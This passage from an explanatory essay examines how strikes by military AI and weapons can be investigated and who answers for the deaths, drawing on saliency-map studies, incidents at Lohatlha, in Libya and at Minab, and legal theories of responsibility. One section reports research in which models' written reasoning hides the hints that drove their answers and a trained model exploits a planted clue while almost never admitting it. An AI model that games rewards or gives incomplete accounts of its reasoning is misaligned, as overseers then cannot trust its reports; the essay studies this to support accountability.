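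Radiologists have tested the maps on chest X-rays, where doctors can mark the diseased area. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods with models trained specifically to find the area. They used a score on which 1 is perfect:

| Condition | Eight map methods | Model trained to find the area |
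|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

The researchers also checked whether the maps changed when the model's weights did, and whether repeated training gave similar maps. Each of the eight methods failed at least one test. The scores in the table are hard to interpret because a map that highlights an area outside the lung might be inaccurate, or it might correctly show that the model relies on that area.

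An investigator would most want a map to reveal a cue that nobody suspected, like the tyre tracks that the launcher model relied on. In a 2022 paper, Adebayo and three colleagues trained models to depend on false cues, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray or a slight blur. The methods they tested were ineffective at exposing cues that the viewer did not already know about, especially the blur. So a map may help investigators confirm that a model relied on tyre tracks, but only if they already suspect it. The radio bursts would not appear on a map of the picture.

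### The system's own reasons

A targeting model that only scores pictures produces no written reasons, but a language model that plans missions or summarises intelligence may produce pages of them before its answer. An investigator would naturally start by reading those pages.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. It did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

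In another part of the study, researchers trained a model in settings where it earned points for following a planted clue to a wrong answer. It learned to exploit the clue in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so length was not a sign of candour either.

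Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not influence a model, and then finds no mention of it. If models mention a hint 25 per cent of the time when it influenced them and never otherwise, the probability that it influenced this one falls from 50 per cent to 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 43 per cent, so the missing mention is very weak evidence. A mention is more useful, because she can remove the hint in a replay.

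Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages should not be applied to newer ones. The study also used hints that were easy to check for. The factors that influence a planning system in a war will usually be harder to isolate, so an army could not easily measure the rate for its own system.

### The gun at Lohatlha and the drones in Libya

Most incidents cited as killings by malfunctioning robots have much less evidence behind them than Zaporizhzhia. On 12 October 2007, a computerised Oerlikon GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels, killed nine soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. Noah Shachtman's Wired article *Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14* (2007) collected the early theories. An army spokesman assumed a mechanical problem. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the country's air defence guns,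 could not believe the cause was purely mechanical, and recalled seeing a gun go out of control several times during trials.

Early in 2008, the defence minister announced that an inquiry had found a mechanical failure, which press reports traced to a broken pin. According to later accounts, the crew was firing at ground targets under manual control, so the computer may not have been choosing targets. The length of the burst is also uncertain. An early report described the gun emptying two 250-round magazines, while a later one put the burst at 15 to 20 rounds. At the gun's usual rate of about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, the longer burst would have lasted about 27 seconds and the shorter one about a second.

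The mechanical explanation is the better supported of the two because the inquiry had access to the gun, unlike Young. But the armed forces were investigating their own weapon, and without a record of the commands sent to the gun's motors, outsiders cannot rule out that a software fault contributed along with the broken part. The accident is therefore poor evidence about autonomous targeting.

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, became famous in 2021, when newspapers reported that one had hunted down a man in Libya without orders. Their source was a March 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating troops with drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2. The panel described these weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with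 an operator.

The panel did not report a malfunction. If the drones attacked on their own, they were doing what somebody had programmed them to do. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or publish code, settings or a log showing whether its autonomous mode was on. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel's few sentences are not enough to refute him. Investigators can identify the type of drone from wreckage, but to learn which mode it was in, they would need its software, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

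### Minab, 28 February 2026

In the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, American personnel approved the target and Tomahawk missiles hit it. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. No autonomous weapon was involved, but the case is relevant because software helped prepare the strike and months of inquiry have not produced a public account of what the software contributed.

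The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures had shown its walls, separate entrances and playground for years. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The database still listed the site as a military facility.

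That is a fault in the data, and it can be understood without explaining a learned model. AI's role is less clear. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System to process intelligence and help plan strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It added that the language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Officials later told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

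Three people gave CNN an account with a different emphasis. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored these alerts for "expediency". If both accounts are right, people dismissed warnings in one part of the process while trusting software to catch the same problem in another. The published reporting does not show that AI selected the school, or whether software moved it up the list of more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours. The system's own records might show whether software changed the school's priority.

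In a general statement to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon said its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Even if this is true of the Minab strike, it doesn't establish how much the people who approved the target knew about it beyond what was on their screens.

### Who holds the evidence

The public knows more about the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone than about the software behind the Minab strike, although the United States has acknowledged an investigation and Russia has acknowledged nothing. This is because Ukraine had the drone's wreckage, including its computer, and wanted to publish what it found. In Minab, Iran has the ruins, but the United States has the database, the alerts and the approvals.

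Outside investigators can learn a great deal about a strike. Airwars identified the dead by name from dozens of sources, matching children with siblings and parents. Amnesty International (2026) spoke to a resident in touch with four people who had direct knowledge of the attack. But even the time of the strike remains uncertain. The provincial governor put it at 10.45 a.m., while a teacher who survived put the first missile at around 11.16. This kind of work cannot show what a targeting officer saw before approving the strike.

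The people who can establish why a strike happened are slow to publish what they find. Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that no final public account had been released after more than 120 days. The same command had taken over 20 months to release its summary of a 2003 Patriot shootdown. Some delay is reasonable in a case with several layers of error, but secrecy and embarrassment would cause the same delay, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

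Civil accident investigation is designed to avoid this. The investigators of the Uber crash did not work for Uber, and they could examine the car's data, the in-car video and the company's procedures. They found much that a search for a coding error would have missed. Uber had cut the number of people monitoring each car from two to one, had no formal safety plan, and allowed new software onto public roads without a defined set of track tests. Macrae concludes that other autonomous systems should carry event recorders like those in airliners, that people outside the company that collected the data should have access to it, and that trained, impartial investigators should examine the organisation as well as the machine.

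He also wants these inquiries kept entirely separate from any process that assigns blame, as they are in aviation. An operator who lowered the drone's attack threshold is more likely to admit it to someone who cannot punish her. But if the driver's family goes to court, the court may be unable to obtain the best evidence of what happened.

Much of this could work inside one army or alliance. A security-cleared body outside the chain of command could keep a sealed copy of every software version the military deploys. The army could also publish each version's checksum in advance, which would reveal nothing useful about the code but would prevent anyone from later giving investigators a corrected version without detection. The drone would still have to record which version it was running, and that record would have to survive.

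The model seems much harder to apply between enemies. Russia will not send Ukraine its training data, and neither side will accept the other's investigators. Macrae's advice to record near misses as well as disasters may be the most practical part for an army, because the machine usually survives a near miss. Some of the Russian drones tested in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and their computers could still be read. An army's own drones return from many flights with their logs intact, including flights on which the score for a harmless lorry reached 0.94.

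## Who answers for the deaths

Even if the investigators cannot tell which of the four histories of the lorry strike is true, the driver's family will want to know who answers for his death. He was a harmless farmer in three of the histories, but in the fourth he was passing firing data to the rocket crews, so the law of war allowed an attack on him while he was doing it. Some rules of blame, punishment and payment apply only if somebody can establish what happened inside the drone, while others apply regardless.

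### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create such gaps. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
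2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control as long as the machine works as its maker specified. If it departs from the specification, the maker is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it operates does things that its maker could not predict and its operator did not choose.
4. Nobody therefore had enough control over those acts, and it would be unjust to blame anyone for them.

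Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

This step makes blame depend on whether the drone malfunctioned. The maker is responsible for the recycled track number, and the army is responsible for the bad rule about long vehicles. If a learned model mistook the pipes for launch tubes, blame depends on the specification, so the wording of a contract could decide whether the family blames a company or a soldier. The maker is to blame if the drone was supposed to attack only real targets, but whoever launched it is to blame if the drone only had to meet the 95 per cent requirement.

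The third step does not fit the lorry drone well. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning in use, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The drone's model finished learning before the flight, so engineers could test the exact version that flew. Matthias would reply that test statistics cannot rule out a particular error, and so do not help to assign responsibility. That does not seem to follow. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is to blame for the crash, even though he did not know whether a car was coming, because he knew the risk.

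Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Armies owe their enemies this much respect, he thinks, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns and makes its own choices, they could neither predict nor control them, much as parents do not control their grown children.
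- **The commanding officer.** His orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it.
- **The machine.** Punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously.

He concludes that using such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's main example is an aircraft whose artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in its orders, and that the aircraft had reasons, perhaps that prisoners would take too many resources to guard. The responsibility gap he describes therefore concerns bad decisions that are not malfunctions. He would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, and he would treat a merely unpredictable weapon like long-range artillery, whose commander accepts the risk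 that some shells will land off target.

The lorry drone looks much more like the artillery. To distinguish the two, Sparrow would have to show that the drone chose the lorry in some deeper sense, and he concedes that this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". His conclusion depends on that distinction, so the concession weakens his argument. He also accepts that some deaths in every war are nobody's fault, and condemns a weapon only if such deaths are typical of it.

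### Sharing the blame

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately. Schulzke (2013) replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility between people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If a weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors share responsibility for what it does. In the lorry case, they might include the official who accepted 95 per cent, the general who sent the drone over farmland and the operator who chose the threshold for an attack.

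Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same division of labour. It argues that because the machine, its developers and its operators all contribute to a decision, no single actor can definitively be held responsible. Schulzke does not need a single actor, because he divides responsibility among several, but he has difficulty saying how large each share is.

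In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that a commander who gives a drone a task beyond its abilities is to blame for the result, and compares this to a case involving human soldiers. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private Steven Green and three other soldiers left their post to rape a 14-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi. Green murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had earlier told an army combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had also told his battalion commander, but the Army kept him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to use force properly.

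This works well if there was evidence that the drone was unfit. But Green bore most of the blame for the murders, whereas a drone cannot bear any, so only its superiors' shares remain. These may be very small if they tested the drone carefully and each accepted a reasonable risk. Schieman answers that sophisticated weapons place a heavier burden of foresight and competence on the people who use them. That would increase the superiors' shares, though some accidents would still happen without negligence.

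In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. A defence minister who had signed such an undertaking would have to answer to the driver's family even before anyone had explained the strike. The family could hold the minister to account, though the minister might have done nothing wrong. Few ministers would want to sign, and Adam Mickiewicz University's *A Moral Bind?* criticises philosophers for neglecting how military institutions and their incentives work in practice.

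### War crimes

Human Rights Watch (2015) called the existing legal mechanisms "ill suited and inadequate" for fully autonomous weapons. The main difficulty in criminal law is the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members of the court, but its definitions are the usual reference point.

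According to McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, a prosecutor can prove the war crime of attacking civilians only by showing that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack and knew that they were civilians. McDougall adds that for the related crimes of wilful killing and murder, it is enough that the accused knew the victims' status and was aware that they would die "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

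A mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who sees the label "target" and a score of 0.96, and honestly takes the lorry for a launcher, has made such a mistake. Her guilt does not depend on whether the label came from a reused track number or a misread bundle of pipes. The court needs to know what she believed, and can often establish that without knowing what went wrong inside the drone.

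McDougall lists several cases in which a prosecution could succeed, at least in theory:

- An operator deliberately gives the weapon unlawful targeting instructions.
- A programmer deliberately makes it attack civilians, and an innocent commander launches it.
- A programming error makes it attack indiscriminately, somebody in charge finds out, and that person keeps using it.
- Somebody sends it into a crowded area knowing that it cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters.

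The third case is relevant to the fleet of 200 drones that attacked farm trailers. Their commander could be guilty of a war crime if he learned that an update was causing the attacks and let them continue. He probably would not be if he spent two hours unable to tell whether the strikes were errors, because he would lack the necessary knowledge. The harder an error is to recognise, the longer he can keep the drones flying without committing a crime.

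McDougall's hard case is a weapon that passes every reasonable test and then kills civilians in a way nobody predicted, too quickly for anyone to stop it. Under the Rome Statute, nobody appears to be guilty. Heller calls such deaths "non-criminal accidents" and points out that a soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a war criminal either. He thinks a gap in accountability matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with soldiers.

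The accountability gap is already large without autonomous weapons. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military blamed human errors compounded by failures of procedure and equipment. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

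### Accepting a known risk

Lawyers disagree about whether a person who knowingly accepts a risk to civilians should also be guilty. Many legal systems punish recklessness, or a similar state of mind called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm may occur and goes ahead anyway. The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted this standard for relevant war crimes. McDougall reads the Rome Statute as excluding it except in a few special cases.

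The difference matters for a weapon with a known error rate. Take again the drone that wrongly attacks one harmless vehicle in 10,000 and encounters 5,000 on each flight around a market town. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack rises quickly with the number of flights:

| Flights | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% |
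| 5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

An officer who orders one flight takes a risk, which would matter only under the lower standard, but one who orders 20 is virtually certain that the drone will attack somebody harmless. A prosecutor might therefore argue that he meets even the Rome Statute's standard. The defence would answer that any general who begins a long campaign is virtually certain that his soldiers will kill some civilians by mistake, and that this does not make every general a murderer. The Statute does not specify whether to count the risk by the strike, the flight or the campaign. An officer can be virtually certain that the drone will make such a mistake only if somebody has measured its error rate, so careful testing could make him easier to prosecute.

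Punishing recklessness would still not resolve McDougall's hard case, because someone who relies on thorough tests and launches the drone in similar conditions is acting as a reasonable person would. Lowering the standard further, to negligence, could make a scapegoat of an officer.

Some lawyers deny that a lawfully launched weapon can do something nobody foresaw. Charles Dunlap argues that launching a weapon expected to attack in unforeseeable ways is itself a punishable breach. McDougall replies that no software test is exhaustive, so unforeseen actions can still follow a lawful launch. Dunlap's argument is convincing for a drone that nobody has tested over farmland, but much less so for one that has completed 30,000 trials there without error.

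### Commanders, buyers and programmers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine looks promising because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, and diplomats at the United Nations have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. If the operator made an honest mistake, she committed no crime either, so the commander has no crime to answer for. Peter Margulies has proposed extending the doctrine to the supervision of machines, with a duty of "dynamic diligence" that includes real-time monitoring and frequent reviews of a weapon's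 output. McDougall doubts that this would help much. Prosecutors could probably charge a commander directly if he neglected such duties badly enough, and he would still not be guilty if he performed them all.

Other proposals move the blame further from the battlefield. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy and field a weapon accountable for foreseeable failures in its legal review and testing. Neha Jain would hold a commander responsible for authorising a weapon's use if the commander should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Both proposals would encourage more careful testing. Under either, an official who approved the lorry drone without asking how it performed at dusk would be held responsible, but one who asked and received a good answer would not, even if the drone then failed.

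Programmers are even harder to prosecute. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack point out that programmers usually finish their work before the war begins, while a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict. To convict a programmer of assisting a crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the programmer acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit. The programmer who recycled track numbers had no such purpose.

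### Malfunctions, accidents and errors

Seixas-Nunes (2022), in *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, assigns responsibility according to the cause. He distinguishes hardware malfunctions from "accidents", which are violations of the law of war caused by human fault, and "errors", which are violations caused by the system's software alone. He wants *dolus eventualis* added to the Rome Statute so that courts can convict individuals for some accidents. He holds the state that deployed the weapon, rather than any human operator, responsible for errors.

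His scheme sensibly treats the bad rule about long vehicles as an accident, for which the staff officer might be guilty if he foresaw that the rule would catch farm lorries and issued it anyway. The misread pipes are an error, so the state answers. The recycled track number is harder to classify, because the software caused the strike but a human wrote the faulty code. The programmer is protected if the strike counts as an error, but may be investigated for individual fault if it counts as an accident. Many software failures could be classified either way, so lawyers would often argue about the category.

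His scheme also requires evidence about the cause, which is scarce when models are opaque. He therefore argues that targeting algorithms should be able to record the fundamental facts used to select a target. If the lorry drone had recorded "stopped before each salvo; radio bursts at the same times", a court could begin to check the claim. Such a record would help only if it showed what the model had actually relied on, and saliency maps and written reasoning often fail to show this.

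### The nearest person

Bo, who holds that human and machine errors cannot be separated, would object to sorting strikes by cause. Earlier decisions, through the safeguards and habits they leave in place, can make someone's mistake almost inevitable. For example, a drone operator might lower the attack threshold because the model missed a real launcher the day before. The model missed it because a labeller who had never seen a launcher tagged the training pictures badly, and the labeller had never seen one because the contractor hurried the work.

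Blame tends to fall on the person at the end of such a chain. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over more of the flying, but responsibility remained with the pilot. The Uber crash in Arizona was similar. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the woman monitoring the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame because she had not been watching the road, but Uber had removed the second person from the car and built in the one-second delay.

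Everyone in the chain may instead find someone else to blame. Bo draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how this happens in ordinary air strikes. The analyst who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander, and the commander believes he acted on good information. Each can sincerely blame the intelligence. An AI system adds more people to the chain and gives them another thing to blame.

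Bo wants lawyers to reconsider the basic elements of a crime. When a machine selects the target, it may be unclear who launched the attack or whose failure to supervise the machine should count. She expects courts to rely more on what people could have foreseen, and to punish failures to act as well as actions. To decide whether a developer's conduct caused a death, for example, a court may ask whether the developer could have foreseen it, which may be impossible to determine if the model is opaque. These are predictions, since she had found no prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting when she wrote in 2025. She is clearer about where the present tests fail than about what should replace them, and any replacement would still have to let a criminal court convict or acquit particular people rather than a whole system.

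### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct must be attributable to the state and breach one of its obligations.

Attributing a death to a state is the easy part. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, does so through the commander's decision to launch, which is an act of the state even if he exceeded his authority. Nobody has to trace the death to a line of code. Pacholska also suggests that the law could treat a highly autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, though no state has tried this. A court would then not need to find fault with a commander who had done his job properly.

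Whether there was a breach is harder to settle, because the general rules do not require fault but a particular obligation may. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks this rule. Some say it does, because the rule describes what an army must not do, whatever it believes. Others say that directing an attack at civilians implies some intention to hit them. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005, a claims commission declined to hold Eritrea liable for shelling that destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, because the evidence did not suggest intent or other unlawful conduct. The United States, Israel and New Zealand also read intent into the rule.

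The duty to take feasible precautions is separate. Pacholska illustrates it with a hypothetical automated gun guarding a base. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base carrying machetes, and the gun identifies them as a threat. If the commander asks sentries to look, and they wrongly confirm the threat, he has made an honest mistake and the state has arguably broken no rule. If the gun fires by itself, nobody has done everything feasible to check, and the state is responsible.

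By this reasoning, the army in the lorry case breached its duty if somebody could feasibly have looked at the drone's video before the dive. This holds for all three histories in which the driver was innocent, so nobody needs to know which one is true. It may also hold for the fourth, since an army can breach its duty to check a target even if the target turns out to be lawful. If the drone was out of radio range, the dispute would be about whether the army should have sent it there at all.

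A state might still plead that the weapon malfunctioned. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that made it impossible to meet its obligation. An overlooked design failure, however, could make the state responsible for inadequately reviewing a new weapon. The plea also fails under the 2001 articles if the state's conduct contributed to the situation or the state had assumed the risk.

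So a fin that snapped in flight might excuse the army. The recycled track number probably should not, if reasonable tests would have exposed it. The misread pipes are a still weaker excuse for an army that knew the model's error rate and launched the weapon anyway. However, Pacholska says lawyers have traditionally not counted harm from technical errors as a breach, and she worries about extending that view to every failure of military AI.

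Governments can avoid these questions by paying without admitting responsibility. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but admitted no legal liability. Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. The lorry driver's family could not do this, because only states can bring cases there. If their own government launched the drone, other states may have no reason to act for them.

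### War torts

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes a remedy for deaths caused by autonomous weapons when nobody has committed a crime. Crootof accepts that these weapons will inevitably cause serious violations of the law of war without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and she thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable for such violations. Her model is tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause and took its modern form when the Industrial Revolution filled factories and railways with dangerous machines. She recommends a similar body of law for serious violations of the law of war, which would hold the state that used the weapon accountable.

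Space law has a precedent for holding states liable whether or not anyone was at fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, without having to prove why the satellite had failed, and eventually received three million.

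The proposal's definition has a weakness. If the state pays only for violations, and an honest mistake is not a violation, the driver's family may get nothing for the misread pipes, so compensation still depends on fault. Crootof avoided this in a second article, in 2022, by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* instead recommends a limited form of strict liability (liability without fault) for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

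A compensation scheme limited to autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths. Suppose infantry would wrongly kill 20 civilians a year in a district and autonomous drones would kill five, but the state pays $200,000 for each death only if a drone caused it. The drones would then cost $1 million a year in compensation and the infantry nothing, so an army short of money would have a reason to use infantry, even though they would kill 15 more people. Crootof's later proposal would remove this incentive by covering all weapons.

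Civil liability does not satisfy people who want someone punished. McDougall observes that most critics of the accountability gap think such liability fails to capture the seriousness of an unlawful killing, and that civil claims face many legal hurdles of their own. A rich state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war if they are small. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed, far less than the price of most guided missiles.

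The practical obstacle to no-fault liability is that states would have to agree to create a tribunal or claims commission, and the states that use the most force would pay the most. The tribunal would not need to explain the drone's action, but it would still have to establish what the driver was doing with his radio to decide whether he was a civilian.

### Makers

The family might try to sue the company that built the drone. Rethinking SLIC, a legal blog, points out that tort law does not require the same state of mind as criminal law, so a careless manufacturer may be liable even if a war crimes court could not convict it. In the United States, however, two defences protect military contractors.

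One comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

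1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and performance, which officials are entitled to make. If contractors had to pay for those choices, they would pass the cost back to the government. The defence does not normally cover a manufacturing defect, such as a badly welded hatch, because the equipment then does not match the approved design.

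Software fits this distinction awkwardly. The recycled track number is in every copy of the drone, like a design defect, but no official approved it. If the contract required each vehicle to keep its own number, the code did not conform and the defence should fail. With the learned model, the company would say the government approved a 95 per cent requirement and the drone met it. The family could reply that the requirement specifies a result and leaves the design to the company, so officials never made the trade-off the defence is meant to protect. It is hard to say which argument would win.

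The court included the condition about warnings so that contractors would not hide what they knew. But it covers only dangers they know about, so a company that never investigates why its opaque model gives weight to deep tyre tracks has nothing to disclose.

The other defence comes from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. Courts have extended this protection to contractors. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued both the government and companies that had worked on Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims without deciding whether Aegis was badly designed. It reasoned that the armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in combat, and that the companies should not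 owe one either. A year later, a trial court in California applied the same reasoning to an alleged manufacturing defect in a missile that had killed American Marines in the Gulf War.

In November 2025, the Supreme Court heard arguments on whether the exception protects a contractor that disobeyed the military. The case, *Hencely v. Fluor*, concerns a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. If the exception covers only contractors that followed the military's instructions, liability would depend on whether a death resulted from a malfunction or a specification error. The company that wrote the faulty tracking code could be liable, while the company that met the 95 per cent requirement would be protected. If the exception covers both companies, the cause of a death in combat would not affect their liability.

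The army has better remedies than the family. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war", although the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product.

### What each party gains from the word "malfunction"

The table shows who would probably answer for the driver's death under each rule.

| Rule | Recycled track number | Bad rule about long vehicles | Pipes mistaken for launch tubes | Sound inference |
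|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias's rule for ordinary machines | The maker | The army | Maker or army, depending on the specification | Nobody, if the attack was lawful |
| Shared moral responsibility | Programmers, testers and their managers | The officer and whoever approved the rule | Those who accepted the error rate and chose the area | Perhaps those who launched a drone they could not check |
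| Rome Statute | Nobody, unless someone knew of the fault and kept using the drone | The officer, if he was virtually certain it would kill civilians | Nobody, unless someone knew the drone was unreliable among civilians | Nobody |
| Seixas-Nunes's division | The state, or an individual if it counts as human fault | The officer, if he accepted the risk | The state | Nobody, as there was no unlawful attack |
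| State responsibility | The state, if a check was feasible | The state, if a check was feasible | The state, if a check was feasible | Possibly the state, for not checking |
| War torts (2016 version) | The state, if the strike was a violation | The state, if the strike was a violation | The state, if the strike was a violation | Nobody |
| US claims against the maker | Possibly the maker, if the combat exception does not apply | Nobody, as the army wrote the rule | Probably nobody | Nobody |

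Matthias's rule, Seixas-Nunes's division and the *Boyle* defence all depend on knowing the cause. Under them, the army wants a finding of malfunction, which moves the blame to the company, while the company wants a finding that the weapon worked as specified, which moves it back. This rivalry may be useful, because it gives each side a reason to produce evidence against the other. It disappears if the combat exception protects the company whatever the finding.

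Criminal courts need to know what people knew and intended, and the cause matters mainly as evidence of that. People under suspicion benefit from saying "malfunction", because it implies that nobody meant to kill the driver. Saying "nobody can explain it" would help them almost as much. Because knowledge creates liability, a commander may prefer not to receive reports about problems such as recycled track numbers. Once he has received one, he can no longer claim an honest mistake.

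The cause of a strike matters less to a state's responsibility if the breach was its failure to check the target, but it matters more if the state pleads *force majeure*. A government therefore has two convenient explanations. It can call the strike a technical malfunction if the victims were obviously civilians or, if their status is unclear, say that the system detected something people had missed. Outsiders could not easily disprove either claim if the model was opaque and the radio had burnt.

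If the state pays whether or not anyone was at fault, it has much less to gain by calling a strike a malfunction. But if it pays only for civilians, it gains by saying that the driver was working with the rocket crews. The ministry would also have its own reason to find the cause, because an uncorrected fault could mean another payment the following week.
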